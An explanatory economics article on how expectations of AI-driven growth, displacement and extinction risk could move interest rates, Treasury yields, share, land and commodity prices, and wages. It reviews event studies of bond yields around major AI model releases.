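The bond manager PIMCO suggests precautionary saving as one reason yields fell around releases of new AI models. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* (2026) contrasts AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, when new tools mostly made workers more productive, incomes rose widely, and estimates of the natural rate rose. PIMCO infers from today's share prices that a smaller group of capital holders will receive most of the gains from AI. It expects the downward pressure on rates to last through the near to medium term but accepts that AI may still raise growth in the long run.

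The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Share prices may show which companies investors expect to profit, but not whether workers are saving more.

### Would AI make government debt safer?

Unlike the rate on a perfectly safe loan, the yield on a government bond includes compensation for the risk that a government with too much debt will let inflation erode it. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth would reduce this risk, so Treasury yields could fall even if the safe rate rose.

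Their argument starts from the US federal budget. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy, because rising real incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less to growth. The cost of Medicare, for example, depends mainly on how many people turn 65. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces official budget projections, estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

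Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion. That is 4.2% of the debt's market value and implies that nominal yields would fall by 0.71 percentage points, according to the abstract of their working paper, reprinted by Lewis (2026) in *Money Supplies*. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth, federal debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the CBO's baseline.

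These calculations already include a rise in real interest rates of roughly one point for each extra point of growth in the long run. Without it, the $1.3 trillion gain would be $2.5 trillion. The argument is therefore compatible with the Ramsey rule. Part of the predicted fall in yields also comes from lower expected inflation, which reduces nominal yields but not real ones. The three economists attribute 0.39 points of a 1.01-point fall to expected inflation, 0.44 to a smaller term premium and 0.17 to the extra value investors place on holding Treasuries. Elsewhere they put the total fall from the same growth at about 0.7 points, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

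Uncertainty about growth also helps bondholders in the model. One extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108%, while one point less lowers it by 87%. If the two are equally likely, the average gain is about 10%.

In the baseline, the government's expected deficits over the next thirty years, before interest payments, have a present value of $12.5 trillion, so the whole $32 trillion that investors pay for the debt depends on surpluses after 2055. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, says that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries. If so, Treasuries have room to become safer again, but Congress could also give away the budget gains from faster growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

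A more basic objection is that AI growth might produce less tax revenue than ordinary growth. Many governments tax wages more heavily than profits, and automation shifts income from wages to profits. Suppose a government takes 35% of wages and 20% of profits. If wages fall from 60% of income to 55%, and profits make up the rest, its revenue falls from 29% of income to 28.25% with no change in tax rates.

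*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) builds this effect into a model of the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, yet the deficit grows by nearly 1% of total income, almost entirely because of the shift towards lightly taxed capital income. Spending on public services such as health care and education grows with the economy, so it doesn't fall as a share of income to offset the weaker revenue. If governments keep services at their old level, that share falls and the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of income. The fiscal argument therefore depends on governments not spending the proceeds of growth. The European result doesn't carry over directly to the United States, but the CBO's rules of thumb describe ordinary changes in productivity and may miss a large shift from wages to profits.

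PIMCO notes that the argument also leaves out extra spending on benefits. Heavy job losses would make workers want more safe bonds as a precaution, but they would also cut tax revenue from wages and raise spending on the unemployed, which could make government bonds less safe.

### More goods or better goods

In January 2025, Marginal Revolution published an objection by the writer Nicholas Decker that doesn't depend on inequality or risk. He argued that growth can mean more goods or better goods, and that only having more goods clearly reduces the value of an extra dollar. A third television adds little to a home that already has two. But if televisions become much better and stay at the same price, a dollar saved today will buy something better later. People might then save more, so interest rates could fall as AI arrives.

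How strong this objection is depends on how price statistics treat quality. If statisticians treat a doubling in a television's quality as a halving of its price, real spending on televisions has doubled and the Ramsey rule applies as before. If they miss the improvement, each dollar buys twice as much, but people already have twice as much. With risk aversion of 1, these effects cancel and the value of an extra dollar stays the same. An extra dollar becomes about 1.4 times as valuable if risk aversion is 0.5, and half as valuable if it is 2.

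Decker's conclusion is more convincing for products that give people new reasons to spend. Suppose people expect AI to produce a $200,000 treatment that adds ten healthy years to their lives. They might save heavily for it even if they also expected to be richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that the link between growth and rates can fail in such cases. Nobody has shown that AI-driven growth would consist mostly of products like this.

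### Which assumptions raise or lower the rate?

Firms' demand for savings pushes interest rates up, countering the forces that lower them. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that human-level AI could raise investment by 5% or more of US GDP within a fairly short time, and that saving would probably not keep up. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI increases the demand for capital and raises all returns, while longer lives lower interest rates.

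| Assumption | Effect on the safe real rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares in faster growth | Raises it | People who expect to be richer save less |
| Everyone can buy capital, and owning it brings a share of AI income | Raises it, to 10–16% for one-year loans in Maresca's 2025 baseline | Bonds must compete with capital |
| Firms invest heavily in AI | Raises it | Demand for savings grows faster than supply |
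| Workers expect to lose wages and can buy only bonds | Lowers it, to near zero in Maresca's 2026 baseline | Workers save more and accept low returns |
| AI makes job loss more likely and people can't insure against it | Lowers it | Precautionary saving increases |
| New products make future dollars more valuable | Lowers it | People save to buy them |
| Governments keep the extra revenue from growth | Lowers Treasury yields, though the underlying safe rate may rise | Investors worry less about inflation and debt |
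| Automation erodes tax revenue or raises public spending | Raises Treasury yields | Investors worry more about inflation and debt |

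## What would happen to shares, land and other assets?

Higher interest rates lower the price of assets that promise fixed payments, such as bonds. The effect on shares and land is harder to predict, because faster growth could also raise the profits and rents their owners receive.

### Why faster growth need not raise share prices

If dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, then

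price/dividend = 1/(r – g)

Faster growth raises g, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises r. Suppose r = ρ + γg, where ρ is 6% and now includes the equity premium as well as impatience. The ratio becomes 1/(ρ + (γ – 1)g), so faster growth lowers it if γ is above 1 and raises it if γ is below 1.

| γ | Required return at 2% growth | Price/dividend at 2% growth | Required return at 10% growth | Price/dividend at 10% growth |
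|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 12.5 | 26% | 6.25 |
| 1 | 8% | 16.7 | 16% | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 20 | 11% | 100 |

If γ is 2, shares lose half their value because people who expect to be rich care less about extra dividends. If γ is 1, share prices don't change relative to current dividends, because the higher dividend growth and heavier discounting cancel. If γ is 0.5, share prices rise fivefold, but only if 10% growth lasts forever. If growth instead returned to 2% after twenty years, the price-dividend ratio would rise from 20 to 34.5. At the same γ, the formula gives no finite price for permanent growth of 12% or more.

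Even when good news about growth lowers share prices, people who keep their shares may eventually end up richer. With γ = 2, $100 of shares falls to $50 when investors learn that growth will be 10%, but those shares then return 26% a year instead of 10%. After a little over four years, an owner who reinvests the dividends has more than they would have had without the news.

Economists disagree about which row of the table is most realistic. In simple models γ governs both risk aversion and consumption smoothing, but smoothing is what matters here. Chow and colleagues write that macroeconomists often choose values equivalent to a γ above 1, while researchers who study asset prices typically choose values below 1. They cite an estimate based on mortgage borrowers' choices that implies a γ of about 10, at which share prices in the example would fall by three-quarters. Their own estimates from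 growth forecasts average 0.53, at which prices would almost quadruple.

The middle row (γ = 1) is a useful benchmark for other assets too. In this case, a claim on 1% of the economy's future income is worth the same today whether the economy grows by 2% or 10% a year. An asset's price rises only if investors expect it to earn a larger share of total income.

### Why today's shareholders may miss the gains

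The formula assumes that dividends per share grow as fast as the economy, but in the United States they have grown much more slowly. Ritter (2005) reports in *Economic growth and equity returns* that GDP grew by 3.9% a year from 1871 to 2001, while dividends per share grew by 1.1%. At those rates, the economy became about 145 times as large while dividends per share quadrupled. Part of the gap may arise because companies that join the S&P 500 share index tend to pay lower dividends than those they replace.

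Some of the growth went to the owners of new companies. Railways made up 63% of the value of the US stock market in 1900 and 0.2% about a century later. Information technology and pharmaceuticals, which were absent from the market in 1900, made up 34% by the end of 2000. Someone who owned every American share in 1900 would have had to keep buying shares in new companies to own the industries that replaced the railways.

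Existing companies can also dilute their owners by issuing new shares. If a company doubles both its profits and its number of shares, profit per share stays the same. Competition also reduces shareholders' gains. Ritter argues that new technology raises profits only for firms with lasting monopolies, because otherwise rivals adopt it too and the benefits go to customers and workers. Airlines grew enormously over the twentieth century without making their owners rich. Cigarette companies rewarded shareholders very well even though their industry was declining.

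Comparisons between countries give investors little reason to favour fast-growing economies. Across 16 countries from 1900 to 2002, Ritter found a correlation of –0.37 between growth in GDP per person and the real return on shares. Shares returned 4.1% in Japan, which had the fastest growth (2.9% a year), and 6.7% in South Africa, which had the slowest (0.9%). With so few countries, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

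Hsu, Ritter and colleagues (2022), in *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors*, extended the comparison to 21 developed markets through 2019 and found a correlation of –0.31 between returns and growth in GDP per person. In 15 emerging markets, with data mostly from 1988, the correlation was 0.19. Neither was statistically different from zero. Growth in earnings per share was more closely related to returns, with a correlation of 0.54 in emerging markets from 1996. Returns are somewhat more strongly linked to growth in total GDP than to growth in GDP per person, partly because of South Africa, whose population grew from about 5 million to 58 million.

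These results are good evidence that shareholders don't always benefit from growth, but they don't show how AI would affect shareholders. No country in Ritter's data grew by more than 3% a year per person over the century. Share prices may also have been higher from the start in countries that investors expected to grow quickly, which would have lowered later returns. More importantly, workers received much of the past gain from technology as higher wages. If AI replaced workers, that money would go to the owners of capital or, through lower prices, to customers. The split would depend on how much competition AI companies faced.

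Governments might take part of the profits as well. Chow and colleagues think a government could plausibly nationalise, or try to nationalise, a company that developed transformative AI. AI companies might also promise in advance to donate profits above some threshold. Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if AI takes off and $100 if it doesn't, and the chance of a take-off is 10%. Ignoring risk and discounting, the share is worth $190 today. If investors expect the government to take half of the $1,000 after a take-off, the share is worth $140 today.

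### Insurance against being displaced

New technology can hurt shareholders and workers at the same time. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) describes an economy in which innovation cuts the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. People can't fully insure themselves against these losses by buying shares in the firms that will cause them, because some of those firms don't exist yet. Instead, they pay more for existing shares that do well when innovation is fast, and so accept lower returns on them. The three economists say this displacement risk helps explain several patterns in share returns, including the high equity premium.

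Investors can miss out on the gains from new firms. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) write in *Drifting apart* that new firms account for a significant part of the growth in the stock market's total value, and that the gains from creating them go to a small part of the population. In the model in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022), more disruption makes shares in existing firms riskier.

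*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to AI in a model first drafted in April 2025. AI agents wrote most of the July 2026 version from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. He warns that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, but the share valuations don't depend on it.

In the model, each year there is a chance of a sudden AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50%. The breakthrough also halves the typical household's share of consumption, so the household's spending falls by 25%. Because risk aversion is 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, while those from other companies rise by only 20%, so AI shares pay the most when the household most needs money.

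| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Chance that a breakthrough causes extinction | Price/dividend, AI shares | Price/dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% chance of a breakthrough is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. Extinction risk reduces this premium because the insurance that AI shares provide is useless if nobody survives. Investors pay for that insurance through lower returns when there is no breakthrough. With a 1% chance of a breakthrough and no extinction risk, AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without one, compared with 9.7% for other shares.

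Other shares also become more expensive as the breakthrough becomes more likely, even though γ is well above 1. In the basic formula, a high γ lowers share prices because everyone expects to be richer. In Chen's model, the household expects to be poorer after a breakthrough, so it values future dividends more. As with interest rates, the effect on share prices depends on whether buyers benefit from the growth.

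The premium exists because the household can't buy enough of the companies that would displace it. Founders and early investors hold much of the equity, and some of the companies don't exist yet. If households could buy all of the equity, Chen expects the premium would mostly disappear. Government payments to displaced households would also shrink it. If a breakthrough made the economy ten times as large but cut the household's share to a twentieth of its former level, the household's spending would halve. With a 30% tax on AI owners, and 27% of the proceeds lost to waste, its spending would instead rise to 3.5 times its old level.

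Some of this equity has recently become available to the public. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest initial public offering in history. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, only about 6% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Insiders still held billions of shares that they could not yet sell, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

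Anthropic also shows how index investors can miss a new company's early growth. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May, but Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as the likely date for it to join the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, and 21 December for the Nasdaq 100. Funds that track these indexes could still own a little of it indirectly through Amazon and Alphabet, which had bought stakes.

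Chen's figures show that a small risk could have a large effect on prices, but they don't measure how much of today's AI valuations comes from demand for insurance. The model fixes the household's loss at 25% however many AI shares it owns, whereas a real household could reduce its loss by buying more. High prices could also mean that investors expect AI companies' profits to grow quickly. To separate the two explanations, economists could test whether people whose jobs are most exposed to AI buy more AI shares than others with similar wealth and views about AI profits.

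### Why share prices are a poor guide to AI timelines

Very different beliefs about AI can produce the same share price. With γ = 0.5 and the 6% used earlier, an investor who expects almost nothing from AI, with 2% growth and no extinction risk, pays 20 times dividends. An investor who expects AI to transform the economy, with 10% growth and a 4% chance of human extinction every year, pays the same multiple because the extinction risk adds four percentage points to the required return. At that level of risk, AI would probably kill everyone within a generation.

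For this reason Chow and colleagues regard interest rates as better evidence about timelines. Share prices also leave out unlisted companies. If investors had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, stock indices might not have reflected it.

Comparing chipmakers' shares with the rest of the market avoids part of the problem. A change in interest rates affects both groups, so much of its effect cancels out, and many of the largest chipmakers are already public. But a rise in the relative price of chip shares shows only that investors expect higher profits from chipmakers or want the shares as insurance. Those profits could come from a few years of heavy spending on data centres, even if economic growth doesn't accelerate.

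### Bonds and cash

Shared growth most clearly lowers the price of long-term bonds. Suppose a bond pays $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years, and impatience is 1%. If investors learn that growth will be 10% rather than 2%, the bond's price falls from $407 to $37 with γ = 1, and from $549 to $165 with γ = 0.5. The price falls for any positive γ because the payment is fixed. An owner who holds the bond to the end still receives $1,000, but other people will be much richer by then.

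Bond prices would rise instead if frightened workers bought enough bonds, as in Maresca's 2026 model. The effect of extinction risk is also uncertain. Ritter notes that real interest rates on US government bonds were very low in the 1950s and 1960s, when nuclear war seemed a serious possibility, though such a war would probably not have caused extinction.

Cash in short-term deposits does much better than long bonds if rates rise, because its owner can soon reinvest at the new rate. In the example with γ = 1, the short-term real rate rises from 3% to 11%. At 11%, $100 grows to $300 over ten years, slightly outpacing the economy, compared with $135 at 3%. If fears about jobs push rates towards zero, $100 hardly grows at all. Ordinary deposits also lose value if inflation is higher than savers expected.

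### Land and natural resources

AI could build more computers and robots, but it couldn't easily make more city-centre land. Chow and colleagues think the value of land and commodities could "skyrocket" if AI can replace workers but not these inputs. They stress that this depends on how well other inputs can substitute for land, which is highly uncertain.

Suppose landowners receive 5% of all income today and investors expect them to receive 20% in twenty years. With γ = 1, that future year's rent is worth four times as much today as it would be if the share stayed at 5%, however fast the economy grows. The share could also fall. If driverless cars made long commutes easy, or robots made tall buildings cheap, people would have less reason to pay for a central location. Governments could also tax away some of the gain, since owners can't move land abroad.

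Unlike land, raw materials earn no rent while their owner waits to sell, so higher interest rates do more to hold down their prices. Suppose a tonne of copper is expected to sell for $20,000 in twenty years. Ignoring storage costs, it is worth $7,400 today at an interest rate of 5% and only $2,200 at 11%. For it to still be worth $7,400 at 11%, the expected future price would have to rise to about $66,000. AI might raise demand enough for that, but it could also help mining companies find more copper or manufacturers use something else.

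### Chips and energy

Companies that make chips or generate electricity would gain if demand from AI firms exceeded supply. How long the gain lasted would depend on how quickly competitors could expand. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000 during a shortage. If new factories then bring the price down to $15,000, profit per chip falls from $20,000 to $5,000, and the company must sell four times as many chips to earn the same profit.

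Electricity producers face a similar problem, since high prices encourage others to build power stations. Slow permits and grid connections would delay these competitors, but governments regulate many electricity prices and might not let existing producers keep the extra profit. Investors who correctly predict an electricity shortage can also lose money by paying too much for the shares.

### Future wages

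Future wages are the largest asset most working-age people have. Someone who earns $60,000 a year, with raises of 2% a year for thirty years, has future wages worth about $1.19 million at a discount rate of 5%. If AI ended that person's career after ten years, the wages would be worth $518,000. The loss of almost $670,000 is more than most workers have saved. A 20% chance of that loss reduces the expected value of the wages by about $134,000.

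AI could raise wages for people whose work it can't do. If better software let architects design houses faster, builders would need more electricians, whose pay might rise until robots could do the wiring. AI could therefore raise one worker's future wages while nearly wiping out another's. Neither worker can sell those wages in advance or easily insure them.

The table shows how each asset's value would probably change if investors came to expect growth to accelerate and humanity to survive. If humanity went extinct, all of the assets would be worthless.

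| Asset | Expected direction | Mechanism | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in general | Unclear | Profits grow faster, but investors discount them more | Whether γ is above or below 1, and how much goes to new firms |
| Listed AI shares | Up relative to other shares | Higher expected profits and demand for insurance | Competition, taxes, and gains going to private companies |
| Long-term bonds | Down | Fixed payments are worth less to richer people | Workers who fear for their jobs may buy more bonds |
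| Cash | Little immediate change, then higher returns | Savers reinvest at higher short-term rates | Rates may stay low, or inflation may rise |
| Land | Probably up where it stays scarce | Landowners receive a larger share of income | Higher discount rates and substitutes for good locations |
| Natural resources | Unclear | Demand rises, but waiting to sell costs more | New supplies and substitutes |
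| Chip and energy companies | Up during a shortage | AI firms pay more for scarce inputs | How quickly competitors expand |
| Future wages | Down for workers AI replaces, up for those it can't | AI competes with some workers and raises demand for others | Which tasks AI can do, and how soon |

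## How do bond prices react to new AI models?

Yields on long-term US government bonds have tended to fall around the release of major AI models. This evidence comes from event studies, which compare prices before and after news arrives. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields should rise if better AI makes investors expect faster growth.

### How an event study works

Suppose the ten-year yield is 4.2% three weeks before a new model comes out and 4.1% three weeks after. The fall may be due to the model, or to other news such as an inflation report or a bank failure. Economists therefore average the change over many releases. If other news was as likely to raise yields around those dates as to lower them, most of its effect cancels out in the average.

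How well the noise cancels out depends on the number of releases and the length of the window, the period around each release over which economists measure the change in yields. Suppose a yield moves up or down at random by about 0.06 percentage points on a typical day. Over 61 trading days, those moves typically add up to a net change of about 0.47 points. Averaging 30 separate windows cuts this to 0.09 points, so an average fall of 0.1 points would barely stand out. Averaging 30 three-day windows leaves only 0.02 points of noise, but such short windows miss whatever investors learned earlier or understood later.

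Bond prices isolate beliefs about the future better than share prices do because bond payments are fixed. A new AI model doesn't change what an inflation-linked bond will pay, so if the bond's price rises, investors must value future money more than before. A share price can also move because investors expect different profits.

### Thirty release dates

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model. These four companies most consistently had models near the top of Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences between pairs of answers. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi tracked bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before the release to 30 trading days after it.

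On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities after the release of a new AI model, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern.

Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to check whether the falls in yields were due to chance. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases, and measured how yields changed around each set. In the time-shift test, they kept the real pattern of releases but slid the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Unlike the permutation test, this accounts for labs timing their releases in response to each other. But it requires a long stretch of data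 after the last release, so they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect on yields. Economists usually want this probability to be below 0.05. The p-values below include a correction for the number of bond series that Andrews and Farboodi examined, because with a dozen series, one might look unusual by chance.

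| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

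For all releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05. The evidence is fairly good that yields fell over the shorter window, but weaker that they stayed low for six weeks.

### Good and bad news about AI progress

Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear to separate good news from bad. To count, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. They classed a release as good news about the rate of progress if the median forecast moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the forecast moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the good-news releases.

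A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also compared the size of each forecast change with the size of the yield change. With 15 trading days on either side, the rank correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast date moved forward most. With 30 days on either side, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, which could easily be chance.

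Yields also didn't rise around the bad news, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been bad in every respect. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the others. But nearly all of those changes happened in 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95%, which left little room for later releases to raise it.

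### Robustness checks

A single unusual date could distort an average of 30 dates. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around good-news releases every time, although the result was no longer statistically significant without some pairs or trios of dates.

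They also controlled for surprises in economic data, expected stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the fall around good-news releases remained significant for longer-term bonds. The fall was also larger than they would expect if the labs had chosen release dates to match Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions, or reports on inflation, jobs or retail sales.

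When they split the sample into three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), yields fell around good-news releases in all three. Adding 14 releases from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek left the direction unchanged but weakened the statistical evidence. These checks make it unlikely that one unusual date or a regular economic event produced the result, but they can't rule out an unmeasured influence.

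### What the fall implies about growth or extinction

To infer investors' beliefs from bond yields, Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the Ramsey rule that allows for uncertainty. Instead of only extinction risk, it includes the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either human extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs more money. Bonds would be worthless to their owners in both cases, so bond prices don't show which one investors think is more likely.

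AI may take years to affect growth, so this estimate uses only the part of the TIPS yield that covers years 11 to 20. Around the average release, this rate fell by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. If lower expected growth explains the whole fall and γ is 2, investors must have reduced their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.098/2, or 0.049 percentage points. If the extreme outcome explains the whole fall, its yearly probability must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points. Both could also have contributed.

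Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but it should affect distant years more. If long-run growth might be either 1% or 3%, the economy will be 1.01 or 1.03 times its present size after one year, but 1.22 or 1.81 times after twenty. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell by about the same amount however far ahead they looked, so uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall. But they studied so few releases that they might have missed a small effect.

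The implied change per release is small, but multiplied by 30 releases it comes to 1.47 percentage points less expected growth or 2.93 points less yearly probability of an extreme outcome. The growth change would reduce expected growth of 2% to about 0.5%. The probability change would require investors to have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%, equivalent to a 59% chance over thirty years, unless news between releases had raised it. Multiplying by 30 is crude because many of the windows overlap, but Andrews and Farboodi also call the estimates surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

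They also found evidence that a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the price changes. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one (TIPS) that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. If extinction became less likely and nothing else changed, both would gain the same percentage. But long-term ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, perhaps because investors also expected less inflation.

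In other models, yields can fall even though investors expect faster growth. Workers might buy bonds because they fear for their wages, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or investors might think that growth makes federal debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue. Andrews and Farboodi also cite the economist Ricardo Caballero's explanation that gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their money, and that these extra savings push interest rates down. The fall in yields is therefore consistent with investors becoming either more or less optimistic about growth.

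If AI news made a US government default less likely, insurance against default should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern. This is evidence against a change in default risk. It is weak evidence for or against Kung, Lustig and Paron's version of the argument, in which yields fall partly because of a smaller term premium and the extra value investors place on holding Treasuries.

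### What changed from the 2025 version

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi analysed 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including DeepSeek as a fifth lab. They used the median change in yields over 15 trading days on either side of each release. The fall in the thirty-year Treasury yield was significant (p = 0.038), but the fall in the one-year yield was not. They estimated that the average release reduced the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.208 points or, with γ = 2, expected growth by 0.104 points.

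The 2026 estimates are less than half as large as the earlier ones. The extra releases and the change in method may each explain some of the difference. The earlier calculation used ordinary Treasury yields up to ten years ahead, while the 2026 estimates use TIPS yields up to twenty years ahead.

The 2025 version also found that yield moves around releases were of ordinary size but tended to be in the same direction, which surprised Andrews and Farboodi. If investors learned a lot from each release, yields should have moved more than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down. The p-value for the size of the move in the thirty-year yield was 0.764, so there was no sign that releases brought unusually important news to the bond market.

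### Open and closed models

The labs in Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 sample keep their main models closed, so customers can use them only through services run by the labs or their partners. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open-weight ones from companies including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

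From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the thirty-year Treasury yield fell by 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.13 points around releases of open ones. Across all 47 releases, the average change was close to zero. The pattern was similar but weaker for TIPS. The fall around closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up in most checks, but in several of them the rise around open releases couldn't be distinguished from the general trend.

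This gap is hard to explain if yields simply respond to AI progress, because open and closed models use similar technology. Open models are usually less advanced, and many come from Chinese companies, but Björkegren found that neither difference explained the gap. He suggests that open models might encourage more kinds of firms to borrow and invest, which would raise yields. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to go to different people. His data don't show which explanation is right, or whether the releases merely coincided with other news.

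Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This weakens the evidence for Andrews and Farboodi's distinction between good and bad news but doesn't refute it, because about half of his releases were open-weight models, which Andrews and Farboodi excluded. Among closed models alone, his estimates point in the same direction as theirs but are extremely imprecise.

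### Three-day windows and the natural rate

A long window around a model release can pick up a lot of unrelated news. Christensen and Rudebusch argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to interpret news quickly, so they used a window of only three trading days, from the day before each release to the day after. Their sample contains 26 release dates up to September 2025.

Christensen and Rudebusch wanted to know whether AI news could explain why the natural rate of interest, r*, had risen since 2020. They used four daily estimates of r*, each based on the short-term real rate that investors seem to expect five to ten years ahead. All four remove the term premium, and two also adjust for how easily investors can trade the bonds. They then added up each estimate's changes around AI releases, 52 pieces of federal budget news, and Federal Reserve meetings. The table shows the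 changes in percentage points from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

| Data behind the estimate of r* | Total rise | Around AI releases | Around budget news | Around Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries and TIPS | 0.96 | –0.27 | 0.17 | –0.31 |
| Treasuries, TIPS and forecasters' surveys | 1.47 | –0.35 | 0.34 | –0.39 |
| TIPS only | 1.23 | –0.26 | 0.18 | –0.16 |
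| TIPS only, adjusted for ease of trading | 1.00 | –0.23 | 0.21 | –0.06 |
| Average | 1.16 | –0.28 | 0.23 | –0.23 |

Estimates of r* rose by about one percentage point overall but fell by 0.23–0.35 points around AI releases. Only one of the four falls was significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. Much of the overall rise happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI releases couldn't have caused all of it. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rest is unexplained.

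Actual yields fell more than r* did. The average daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report imply that the ten-year TIPS yield fell by about 0.97 percentage points in total across the AI windows, or nearly 0.04 points per release. Most of that fall must have come from smaller premiums or lower expected rates in the next five years, not from a lower r*.

### How much can these designs show?

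Thirty releases provide less information than thirty separate experiments would, because the periods studied around them overlap. Sixteen of Andrews and Farboodi's dates are in 2025, including three within eight trading days in February. Their 61-day windows add up to 1,830 days, but the sample contains only about 800 trading days. To handle the overlap, Andrews and Farboodi assume that the effects of different releases add together and that every release has the same effect, or at least the same effect as others in its good-news or bad-news group. If GPT-5 mattered far more to investors than a minor update released two days earlier, this method could attribute some of GPT-5's effect to the update.

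Even the release dates are debatable. Between the two versions of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi moved the release of xAI's Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch moved Gemini 2.0 back to December, citing Google's own records. If a date is wrong by a few weeks, a three-day window around it can't capture the market's reaction to the release.

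Much of the fall also happens before the release. In Björkegren's data, the thirty-year yield had dropped by 0.12 of the eventual 0.18 points by the day before a closed model came out. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields usually began to fall 10–15 trading days beforehand. Some outsiders get early access. METR, which evaluates AI models, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and rumours can spread earlier still. But nobody has shown that bond traders learned enough from leaks to move yields two or three weeks ahead, so the early fall could also mean that something other than AI lowered yields.

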